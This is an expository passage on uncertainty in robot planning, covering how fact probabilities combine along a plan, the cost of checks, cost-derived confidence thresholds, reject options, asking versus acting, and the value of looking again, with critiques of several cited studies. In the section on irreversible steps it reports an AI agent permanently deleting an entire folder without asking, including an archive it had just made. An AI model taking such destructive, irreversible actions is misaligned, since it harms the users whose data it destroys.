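Some actions remove doubt. Washing makes the mug clean whatever it was before, so the 0.85 no longer matters, and the other four facts are all true with probability 0.795. Carrying the mug to the sink and washing it lengthens the plan from six actions to eight. If any failed action ends the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.795 × 0.95⁸ = 0.528, compared with 0.497 without washing. For a robot that succeeds at 90% of its actions, washing lowers the probability from 0.359 to 0.342. Washing helps only if the two extra actions together succeed more than 85% of the time, or about 92% each.

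Other actions carry uncertainty from one fact to another. After the grasp, "holding mug" is true only if the hand was empty, the mug was on the counter and the grasp worked, so its probability is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.912. Suppose instead that a dirty mug leaves a stain on a clean shelf. Once the robot has set the mug down there, "mug clean" and "shelf clean" both have probability 0.85. They are true in exactly the same cases, so the probability that both are true is also 0.85, not 0.85² = 0.72. Washing the mug afterwards makes "mug clean" certain but leaves "shelf clean" at 0.85.

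A system that assigns a probability to each whole state handles this automatically, because it applies the action to each state and carries that state's probability over to the result. If the system instead stores one number per fact, it can't track how the facts about the mug and the shelf are connected.

### What checks cost

Checking between steps can save a plan when an action fails. Suppose the robot looks after every action, notices 90% of failures and can retry once. Each action now succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993, and all six succeed with probability 0.957 instead of 0.735. The whole plan's probability of success rises from 0.497 to 0.647. Most of the remaining doubt is about the starting facts, and repeating an action doesn't help if the cupboard is shut.

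However, every check can also raise a false alarm. If the system compares five facts with their expected values after each of the six actions, it makes 30 checks. With a false alarm rate of 3% per check and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run where nothing goes wrong is

$$1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 0.60$$

The effect of a perception error depends on how the system responds. If it takes another image, it loses a few seconds. If it accepts a false "mug dirty", the robot goes to the sink and has two more chances to drop the mug. A false "not holding the mug" is worse, because the robot may open its gripper to grasp again and drop the mug.

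One way to reduce false alarms is to check each fact only once, just before the action that needs it. That leaves five checks and a 14% chance of a false alarm. Another is to keep all 30 checks but require a second reading to confirm each alarm. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance from 60% to about 3%. But the same glare may cause an error in both readings. If the second reading repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is still 36%. Confirmation also makes the system miss more real failures, since both readings must detect them. If the misses are independent, detection falls from 90% to 81%.

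### One odd reading or a shift in the belief

A system that keeps a belief does not need a separate rule for confirming alarms, because earlier readings already count as evidence. Suppose "cupboard open" has scored 0.90 in three images. Multiplying the odds, as Azran and colleagues do, gives odds of 9³ = 729 to 1, or a probability of 0.999. Then the model starts to return 0.10. The middle column below shows the belief if the system assumes that the door never moves, and the right column shows it if the system allows a 1% chance before each new image that the door has closed.

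| Readings of 0.10 in a row | Door assumed fixed | Door may close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.096 |

A system that rounds the latest score replans after the first odd reading. A system that waits until its belief falls below 0.8 replans after the second or third, depending on whether it allows for the door closing. RoVLaP's triggers also use accumulated belief, but mainly the combined probability of a set of states.

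If the door really has swung shut, waiting means the robot acts on a false fact for another reading or two. That matters little while it is driving across the kitchen, but a lot when its next move is to push a mug through the opening. Allowing for the chance that the door has moved between readings shortens the delay considerably. Otherwise, a long run of "open" readings raises the system's confidence so high that it is slow to update when the door closes.

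### Planners that multiply step scores

Robotics researchers were combining scores for individual steps before the current work on VLMs and symbolic planners. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a kitchen robot that chooses its next action by multiplying two scores. A language model estimates how likely a skill is to be a useful next step, and a second network estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. Suppose "put the mug in the cupboard" gets 0.6 for usefulness but 0.2 for feasibility because the door is shut, while "open the cupboard" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the robot opens the cupboard and then scores all its skills again.

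SayCan multiplies scores within each step but not across steps, so it has no probability for the whole task to compare with a threshold. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%. It completed all 15 instructions that needed a single skill, but of the 15 longest, it chose a correct sequence for 73% and completed 47%.

Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, multiplied along the plan. Each skill has a learned function Q, which estimates the probability that the skill succeeds in state s if the robot performs it in a particular way a, for instance with a certain grip. Another network predicts the state after each skill, and the next Q uses that prediction. The method then searches for the choices that maximise

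$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t)$$

In one task, the robot has to pull a block closer with a hook before it can pick the block up. Many grips are good enough for lifting the hook, but some leave it too short to reach the block. Such a grip scores well at the first step and badly at the second, so the product of the two scores is low, which rules out the grip. Agia and colleagues don't add the scores because plans with the same sum can have very different chances of success. The scores of a plan with ten steps at 0.9 add up to 9, and so do those of a plan with nine steps at 1 followed by one at 0, but the second plan is certain to fail. The products are 0.35 and 0.

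STAP assumes that the steps succeed independently once the states and actions are given. This is weaker than assuming plain independence, because a poor grip appears in the predicted state and lowers the later scores. But the network predicts only one next state, so it does not carry forward uncertainty about how a step will turn out. STAP also treats the starting state as known. In the mug example, it estimates the 0.735, not the 0.497.

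Q can also be far too high in situations that were absent from the skill's training, such as when a block has tipped over. Agia and colleagues therefore had the system discard the plans with the most uncertain scores. This helped a lot in a packing task with such objects, but slightly reduced the 97% success rate in a task without them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) continues this work and suggests also using the product to guide the task planner's search.

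*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia et al., 2023) combines the STAP product with a language model that proposes the skills. Before the robot moves, the system checks that the predicted states reach the goal. It succeeded in 82% of runs on a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners that choose one step at a time, as SayCan does. On the tasks that required planning ahead, those planners completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished fewer than 20% of the tasks. Text2Motion takes the objects and their positions as given, so a misread starting fact does not lower its score.

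### Predicting facts along the plan

A Q-value covers the success of a whole skill and does not show which fact is in doubt. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, present a system from Brown University and the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute that predicts the facts themselves. In this system, called PACTS, each skill is a network that generates a short sequence of movements together with a value from 0 to 1 for every fact at every moment of the sequence. For placing the mug, "holding mug" would fall towards 0 as "mug in cupboard" rises towards 1. The system uses these values in a loop:

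1. A symbolic planner makes a plan from the current facts and selects its first skill.
2. The skill's network generates movements and predicted facts from the latest image.
3. The robot carries out the first part of the movements and takes a new image.
4. The system rounds the facts predicted for that moment at 0.5. If the skill's effects don't hold yet, it returns to step 2.
5. When they hold, or the skill stops for another reason, the system plans again.

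So the planner still receives only true or false values. The facts in step 4 come from the prediction made before the new image. As printed, the algorithm can end the task because it predicts that the mug will be in the cupboard, without an image to confirm it. This is probably a small risk because the algorithm predicts only one time step ahead, but checking a final image would remove it.

The values may not work as confidence scores either. The network learns from labels that are all 0 or 1, and it generates one possible course of events at a time. If a fact comes true in 70% of cases, a network that had learned perfectly would give it a value close to 1 in about 70% of the generated sequences, rather than 0.7 in each. To estimate the probability, a system would have to generate many sequences and count how often the fact comes true.

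The main test was a two-dimensional game in which the robot presses a button to open a barrier and then pushes two blocks through. Across four versions of the network, PACTS had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 for classifying the facts, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for a separate classifier. Results on two simulated 3D tasks, kitchen work and making coffee, were mixed. PACTS classified the facts better in two of the four versions and performed the tasks better in one. Each comparison used only seven runs per task.

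Quartey and colleagues also closed the barrier while the robot was pushing a block. The system detected the change, replanned, reopened the barrier and finished. This shows the check can catch a real fault, but Quartey and colleagues do not report how often it raises false alarms when nobody touches the barrier.

### Step confidence and whole-run confidence

Calibrated confidence scores for single steps, like those for single facts, do not guarantee a calibrated score for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time.

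They then measured the effect in agents, meaning language models that act over many steps. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B did 512 runs of household chores in the ALFWorld simulator, with at most 50 steps per run. A step counted as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual probability of completing them without a wrong step was 0.622. For 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low because errors cluster, so a run that has gone well so far is more likely than average to keep going well.

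Those products used measured success rates. A system in operation has only the model's stated confidence, so its error can go the other way. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over a chain. In the only condition with a measurable correlation between errors (0.089, barely distinguishable from zero), overconfidence in the single answers had an effect of 0.468, while the correlation had an effect of only 0.048. The questions in a chain were unrelated, so a small effect from correlated errors was expected. The mug plan is also sensitive to overconfidence. If its six actions actually work 90% of the time instead of 95%, the product falls from 0.735 to 0.531. For a plan this short, calibrating the step scores is therefore probably more urgent than modelling how the steps depend on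 each other.

At every step in ALFWorld, the agent also stated how confident it was in its current action and in the success of the whole task. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate for Qwen, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

| Stated confidence in | First ten steps | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| the current action | −0.225 | −0.311 |
| the whole task | −0.117 | +0.420 |

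The two signals ended up wrong in opposite directions, so correcting one would not correct the other. Late in a run, confidence about the whole task was also too high with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in the same household, and with Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a question-answering task. The Gemini result is based on only 13 late readings.

This is partly because successful runs end early. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run that is still going at step 45 is therefore probably failing, but the agent's confidence did not fall accordingly. The number of steps taken predicted success better than the agent's own forecast, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen. For Llama, the forecast scored 0.293, worse than chance. If a robot normally puts a mug away in six actions and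 is now on its fifteenth, the step count is a useful warning sign even without a confidence score.

Lin, Lan and colleagues also looked at the first wrong step in each run. For Qwen, it came about a third of the way through, and the agent's average confidence in that action was 0.86. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to needing as few steps as it had before the error. Only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, because recovering from the error had used up too many of the 50 steps allowed.

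## Setting the confidence level at which to act

Once a system has estimated a plan's probability of success, it has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. A 30% chance of failure may be acceptable if failure means someone has to move a mug, but not if it means broken glass on the floor. The right confidence level depends on how valuable success is and how bad failure would be.

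### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let G be the gain if the plan succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and p the plan success probability. Refusing counts as zero, which ignores any harm done by stopping. On average, acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L, and this is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose putting the mug away earns 10 points and a failure loses 40. The threshold is then 40/50 = 0.8. The original two-step plan succeeds with probability 0.676 if its actions never fail. Carrying it out would therefore score an average of 0.676 × 10 − 0.324 × 40 = −6.2 points, so the robot should refuse. If the actions can also fail, the case for refusing is stronger.

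The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 0.5 if the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success, 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 if it is 99 times the gain.

### Why the threshold belongs to the plan

All five mug facts score above 0.8, so a system that applies the threshold to each fact would carry out a plan that loses 6.2 points on average. A per-fact threshold therefore has to be higher. By the union bound, the five facts are all true with probability at least 0.8 if their probabilities of being false add up to at most 0.2. That allows 0.04 per fact, so each needs a score of at least 0.96. If the facts are independent, the required score drops only to 0.956. With twenty facts, the union bound requires 0.99 each.

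A per-fact threshold that strict also rejects good plans. The four-step plan, which opens the cupboard and washes the mug, depends on only three of the starting facts and succeeds with probability 0.883 if its actions work. Its expected value is 0.883 × 10 − 0.117 × 40 = 4.15 points before deducting points for the extra work. With three facts, the union bound allows a doubt of 0.067 each, so each fact must score at least 0.933. "Shelf clear" scores only 0.92, so the robot would refuse to act.

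So the threshold should apply to the plan success probability. A system that can't calculate it can use its lower bound, 1 minus the sum of the doubts, which is 0.88 for the four-step plan and 0.63 for the original one. Here the lower bound gives the right decision for both plans.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer comes from automatic reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how a machine should recognise printed characters corrupted by wear or electrical noise. The designer assigns a weight, or loss, to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best system minimises the expected loss. The designer can instead fix the share of characters the machine may reject and minimise the errors.

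In the usual modern form of Chow's rule, a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes/no question. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c = 0.2, it answers yes only if that probability is above 0.8.

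The mug example gives the same number. Compared with a success, refusing loses 10 points and failing loses 50. Dividing both losses by 50 gives 0.2 and 1, so c = G/(G + L) = 0.2, and the robot should act only if the plan's probability of success is above 0.8. A classifier can answer "no" when the probability is very low, but a low probability of success only means that the robot should not carry out this plan.

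According to the same paper, the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The scores therefore have to be most accurate near the threshold.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research added a third choice, asking the user, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that reads an incoming email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. It can then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected value plotted against the probability is a straight line. LookOut picks the choice with the highest expected value at the estimated probability. The points where the highest line changes give two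 thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

For the mug, suppose a person always answers correctly and the robot leaves the mug alone if the answer shows that the plan would fail. If the question costs q points, asking is worth 10p − q. It beats doing nothing when p is above q/10, and acting beats asking when p is above 1 − q/40:

| Cost of the question | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
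|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.975 | above 0.975 |
| 4 | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 8 or more | below 0.80 | never | above 0.80 |

0.8 is the right threshold only if the robot's sole alternative to acting is to do nothing. If it can ask a quick question, it should do so even for the four-step plan at 0.883.

Horvitz also varies the thresholds with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. LookOut's users can enter the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz notes that setting a threshold still implies values for the outcomes. A designer who picks a threshold of 0.7 for a plan has implicitly decided that a failure is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a success is good.

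### Tasks attempted and errors made

The confidence threshold determines how often the robot acts and how often it is wrong when it does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines coverage as the probability that a system accepts a case, and selective risk as the expected loss on accepted cases. For the robot, coverage is the share of tasks it attempts. If each failure has a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, selective risk is the share of attempted tasks that fail.

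Take a hundred made-up tasks with calibrated plan success probabilities. Forty have a probability of 0.95, and twenty each have 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. With the mug's gains and losses, the results are:

| Threshold | Tasks attempted | Failures | Error rate among attempts | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 8% | 350 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 11 | 14% | 250 |
| none | 100 | 21 | 21% | −50 |

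The total is highest at 0.8, as the formula predicts. The error rate there is 8% rather than 20% because most accepted plans have confidence well above the threshold. A designer who can tolerate 10% errors doesn't need a threshold of 0.9, which would make the system refuse twenty worthwhile tasks.

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 20 tasks and 6 failures, or 0.3 failures per extra task. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's later finding that the slope of this trade-off always equals the rejection threshold, when the threshold is stated as the largest acceptable chance of error. For the mug, attempting more tasks is worthwhile as long as each extra task adds fewer than 0.2 failures.

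Franc and colleagues compare three ways to state the problem: setting a penalty for refusing, a maximum error rate, or a minimum coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts a case if its expected loss is below a cut-off, refuses it if the loss is above, and may have to choose at random if the loss is exactly at the cut-off. With a 10% limit on errors, the robot in the example would attempt the best 60 tasks plus 5 chosen at random from the group at 0.70, and would fail an average of 6.5 times in 65 attempts.

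An error limit is useful for designers who can't say how many saved minutes a broken glass is worth, but it may give a different cut-off. Each of those five extra tasks loses 5 points on average, so a robot that meets its error limit exactly can still attempt tasks that aren't worth the risk.

### A planner with three bands

Wu and Yu use a threshold of 0.7 in their tabletop planner. A fact counts as certainly true above 0.7, certainly false below 0.3 and uncertain in between. The system works in a loop:

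1. It takes an image, scores the facts and sorts them into the three bands.
2. If the plan needs an uncertain fact and tries remain, the robot moves the camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, and the loop starts again.
3. Otherwise the planner uses the certain facts to make a plan, and the robot executes it.
4. If there is no plan, the system tries again until it has used up its three tries.

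On the last try, the system plans even if a fact it needs is still uncertain. The planner receives only the certain facts, so it may find no plan, in which case the system gives up. The algorithm as printed reports success after executing a plan, without checking the result.

The 0.7 threshold applies to each fact separately, so the system would treat all five mug facts as certain and act on a combined confidence of 0.676. Five facts just above 0.7 would also pass, though if they were independent, they would all be true only 17% of the time.

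Wu and Yu also use separate, lower thresholds for labelling facts as true or false, 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for the other relations. They report that this raised the overall F1 score from 0.28 to 0.68, compared with a single threshold of 0.5. The thresholds alone can't explain the gain. With a uniform threshold of 0.1, the system reportedly found 58% of the true facts, but with the higher, mixed thresholds it found 65%. Lowering a threshold can't reduce the number of true facts found, so something else must have changed between those two tests.

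### What fifty trials can show

In a simulated stacking task with household objects, at a threshold of 0.6, the planner succeeded in 44 of 50 trials (88%) with sensing actions and 39 of 50 (78%) without. Wu and Yu call the difference significant, with a p-value of 0.028. But if the two sets of trials were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to +25 percentage points. If both versions instead faced the same 50 scenes, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 even in the best case, where sensing turned five failures into successes and caused no new failures. Reliably detecting a true difference of ten points would take about 220 trials per version.

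The same table of tests also lists the difference between 44 and 43 successes as significant, a result no valid test could give. Two of the baselines show how large the random variation may be. The paper describes both as a classical planner with perfect information about the scene, but one succeeded in 94% of trials and the other in 86%.

On three other stacking tasks, with 150 trials in total, the success rate was 90.7% with sensing and 86.0% without. Pooled across all four tasks, the rates were 90% and 84%, a difference barely compatible with no effect. Sensing probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

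Wu and Yu also varied the threshold on the three stacking tasks:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82% | 88% | 90.7% | 85% | 78% |
| Sensing actions per task | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

If each success rate rests on about 150 trials, the drop in success as the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9 is unlikely to be chance, but there isn't enough data to tell whether 0.6 or 0.7 is better. On the household objects, the best threshold was 0.6. The printed algorithm allows at most two sensing actions in three tries, so the average of 3.0 sensing actions at a threshold of 0.9 must come from a somewhat different version.

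Wu and Yu attribute the drop at high thresholds to excessive sensing. Another likely reason is that fewer facts count as certain, so the planner more often finds no plan.

In the sweep, leaving the blocks alone and knocking them over count as the same kind of failure. This sets L to zero in the formula, which means a robot that couldn't look again should always act. The sweep therefore shows the threshold at which the robot completed the most tasks in this simulator, not the one a robot should use when mistakes do serious harm.

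### Checking the formulas

Wu and Yu also derive an "optimal threshold" that maximises success rate divided by planning time. They assume that success follows a(1 − e^(−bτ)), where τ is the threshold, and that planning time follows c + dτ. Their result is

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{b}\left(1 + W\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\right) \approx \frac{1}{b}$$

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. They fit b = 4.73 and state that the optimum is 0.73, close to the 0.7 they used. But 1/4.73 is 0.21. The exact expression is worse still, because W(−1/e) = −1, which makes the optimum zero.

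The error comes from a simplification that treats the fixed part of the planning time as negligible. With the fitted values c = 8.2 and d = 12.5, it accounts for nearly half of the time at a threshold of 0.73. Without the simplification, the optimum satisfies

$$e^{b\tau} = 1 + b\left(\tau + \frac{c}{d}\right)$$

which gives about 0.37. At 0.73, the ratio of success to time is 13% lower than at this peak. The fitted success curve also rises with the threshold everywhere, so it can't reproduce the drop above 0.7. It fits the five success rates in the table worse than their plain average does.

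A second theorem limits the number of sensing actions. It assumes that each one removes a fixed share α of the uncertainty, about 29% in their measurements. Starting from uncertainty U₀, the system needs at most

$$k^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\bigl((1 - \tau + \varepsilon)/U_0\bigr)}{\log(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

actions, where ε is the expected calibration error. According to the paper, worse calibration means more sensing. The formula implies the opposite, because a larger ε raises the uncertainty at which the system may stop. With τ = 0.7, α = 0.3 and U₀ = 0.5, the limit is two steps for perfect calibration, one for the paper's own error of 0.073, and none for an error of 0.2. The paper gives two steps for an error of 0.073, which is the answer without the calibration term. Subtracting ε would give the intended behaviour, with a limit of three steps in the paper's example.

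Neither theorem therefore supports choosing 0.7. The evidence for it is the sweep, which favours a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 over 0.9 for this network, these tasks and this simulator.

### When failures have different costs

One objection to a fixed threshold is that some failures are worse than others. Suppose the robot is certain of everything except whether the mug is clean, and putting a dirty mug in the cupboard loses 5 points. The threshold is 5/15 = 0.33, so a score of 0.85 is high enough to act. Now suppose the only doubt is whether the shelf is clear, and the penalty for a broken glass is 200 points. The threshold is 200/210 = 0.95, so a score of 0.92 is too low. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the robot would wrongly refuse to act in the first case and wrongly act in the second.

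When an action can fail in several ways, the robot should act if pG is greater than the sum of each failure's probability times its cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting also varies from case to case. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets the confidence threshold according to each action's stake, so doubling the stake halves the doubt an agent can accept.

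Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, apply the idea to voice assistants. They assume that a question always resolves the doubt. If a correct action scores 1, asking first subtracts 0.3 and a mistake scores −1, the assistant should act without asking when its confidence is above 0.85. If a mistake scores −10, the threshold rises to 0.97. An assistant may be 95% confident that someone is speaking to it, 95% confident that the person is authorised and 95% confident that it heard correctly. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.86, which is enough to read out the weather but not to place an order. In their simulations, taking risk into account cut wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to at most 0.05%. On recorded audio, such mistakes were about five times as common without the risk input.

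*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns costs to executing, asking and refusing when a robot receives a written instruction that is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about it costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If the instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, executing costs 20(1 − p) on average and asking costs p + 2(1 − p). Executing is therefore cheaper when p is above 18/19, or about 0.95. The threshold is 5/6 if the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, and 2/3 if it is either clear or infeasible.

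The gate executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which was a prompt that told the model the costs. Derner fitted the gate to 432 labelled instructions, whereas the alternatives had no training examples. Without refitting, the gate's cost in new settings was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher.

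Any fixed threshold already implies a loss for a broken glass, as Horvitz noted. Even if nobody knows that loss to the nearest point, writing down an estimate makes it easier to question. It also separates the losses from the probabilities, so when the household buys more fragile glasses, someone can raise L without retraining the perception module.

### Steps that can't be undone

Irreversible steps seem to require a higher confidence threshold. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits later corrections, so the harm it can do includes everything that follows from it. In a software example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a folder. It deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made.

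The cost formula already covers this if L includes the later consequences. Irreversibility alone is only a rough guide to the size of L. Pouring away cold coffee is irreversible but hardly matters. A mug put on the wrong shelf of a shop can be moved back, but someone may spend an hour searching for it first.

The timing of irreversible actions matters more. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. A better planner can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, but the designer can move actions that are hard to undo to the end of the task.

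The mug robot could pick up the mug under a lenient threshold and apply the strict one just before placing it, when the camera is closer to the shelf. If confidence in "shelf clear" has dropped from 0.92 to 0.80 by then, the robot can still return the mug to the counter.

### When the scores are wrong

When confidence scores are miscalibrated, the system can act on plans whose true probability of success is below its threshold. Suppose five independent facts each score 0.96 but are true only 92% of the time. The system calculates a plan success probability of 0.815 and acts, but the true value is 0.659. An error of four percentage points per fact becomes an error of almost 16 points for the plan. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this as a general objection to Chow's rule, since the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real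 system has.

One way to set the threshold is to run a few hundred labelled tasks and pick the threshold that gives the best total value or an acceptable error rate. This can work even when the scores aren't accurate probabilities, because Franc and colleagues show that a system needs only a score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss. For example, if the system should act when its probability of being right is at least 0.8, and a score of 0.9 really means 0.8 for every plan, the engineer sets the threshold at 0.9.

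This doesn't work if the errors differ between plans. If the network is overconfident about "clean" and underconfident about "open", a plan that depends on a clean mug can score higher than a safer one, and no single cut-off can then accept the safer plan and reject the other. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities contain errors. For a planner, it is probably better to correct each predicate's scores before combining them, because one plan usually depends on several predicates.

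Derner's experiments show that calibration can abruptly change a robot's behaviour. One version of the gate asked a model to classify each instruction ten times and turned the votes into probabilities. The votes were often unanimous, so a single fitted number determined the probability assigned to "clear" when it received all ten votes. With the costs above, the gate executes the instruction if that probability is above about 0.89 and asks otherwise. For two of the six model configurations, the probability fell below this threshold, and the robot never executed a clear instruction. On a separate set of smart-home instructions, these configurations had a cost of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 with the full gate, which also used the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

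## Looking again before acting

If a plan falls short of the confidence threshold, the robot can look again before giving up. But looking takes time and often leaves the decision unchanged, so the system needs a way to estimate first whether another look is worth the time.

### What one look is worth

The value of a look is what the robot can expect to gain by deciding after it, minus what it would gain by deciding now, less the cost of looking. Let V(p) be the value of the better choice, acting or refusing, when the plan succeeds with probability p. Refusing counts as zero, so V(p) is the larger of 0 and pG − (1 − p)L. If a look costs c and its result o changes the plan's probability from p to p_o, its net value is

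$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(p_o) \;-\; V(p) \;-\; c$$

With G = 10 and L = 40, the robot should act only if the plan's probability of success is above 0.8. The two-step mug plan succeeds with probability 0.676 if its actions work, so without looking again the robot should refuse. Suppose each look deducts 1 point and settles one fact for certain, and the robot abandons the plan if the fact is false. Confirming that the mug is clean raises the plan's probability to 0.676/0.85 = 0.795, just below the threshold, so the robot refuses whatever it sees and loses a point by looking. Confirming any other fact raises the probability less, to 0.751 for "cupboard open" and only 0.683 for "hand empty", so no single look is worthwhile.

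A look can therefore be informative but useless. Wu and Yu recommend an information-gathering action when the uncertainty about the state, multiplied by the information gained, exceeds the action's cost. Finding out whether the mug is clean yields 0.61 bits of information, but here it changes nothing. If the robot has no idea whether a radio is on, checking yields a full bit, the maximum for a yes/no question, but doesn't help it put away a mug.

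### Why several looks can pay when one does not

If the mug is clean, the robot can then check the cupboard. If the cupboard is open, the plan's probability rises to 0.883, and acting is worth 4.2 points on average. Both facts are true with probability 0.765, so the average over all cases is 3.2 points before deductions for looking. The first look always takes off 1 point, and the second takes off 1 point in the 85% of cases where the robot gets that far, leaving an average of about 1.3 points.

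The same calculation for longer sequences gives:

| Facts checked, in order | Chance that all are true | Plan success if they are | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.850 | 0.795 | −1.0 |
| clean, open | 0.765 | 0.883 | 1.3 |
| clean, open, shelf clear | 0.704 | 0.960 | 3.0 |
| clean, open, shelf clear, on counter | 0.683 | 0.990 | 3.2 |
| all five | 0.676 | 1.000 | 2.8 |

The best policy is to check four facts and leave out "hand empty", which is so likely to be true that checking it isn't worthwhile. Checking the most doubtful fact first also helps, because the robot then abandons a bad plan sooner and skips the remaining checks. A system that evaluates each check on its own would refuse to act immediately and lose the benefit of this policy.

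Rating each look on its own works better when the robot would otherwise act. The four-step plan, which opens the cupboard and washes the mug, is already worth about 4.2 points before deducting the extra work. Checking the shelf first raises this to 6.4 points after deducting the effort of looking, because the robot can then avoid a likely cause of failure.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a conference paper from 1991, describe this problem in medical diagnosis. A program that values each test separately may stop testing even though a pair of tests would be worth the money. They propose ranking the tests by individual net value, then valuing the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any group has a positive net value, the program orders the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation after seeing the result.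 This needs far fewer calculations than trying every sequence. However, the mug robot couldn't use this ranking to choose its first look, because all five looks have the same individual value of −1.

In practice, the shortcut does more harm in some problems than in others. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which choosing one test at a time did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin, 2009) studied how to choose the best of several items after noisy measurements. Evaluating each measurement on its own often badly underestimated the value of measuring, and a method between evaluating single measurements and evaluating full sequences did much better.

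There is no general way to find the best sequence efficiently. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives an exact, efficient method for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, such as one sensor's temperature readings over time. With two such sensors that influence each other, the problem is already NP^PP-complete, a class that researchers believe to be much harder than NP-complete problems. Real systems therefore use a simpler belief, consider fewer actions or plan only a few looks ahead, according to the survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025). The mug task needs no such simplification because its five facts allow only 326 sequences of looks, including not looking at all, and a program can evaluate every one.

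### Adding up repeated views

The calculation so far assumed perfect looks. A second answer from a VLM doesn't settle a fact but only shifts its probability. RoVLaP's method of multiplying the odds can also be written as adding log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

After each image, the system adds the log-odds of the new score to those of its current belief. A score of 0.5 adds 0, a score of 0.8 adds 1.39, and a score of 0.2 subtracts 1.39. If the belief starts at 0.5, three scores of 0.8 raise its log-odds to 4.16, a probability of 0.985.

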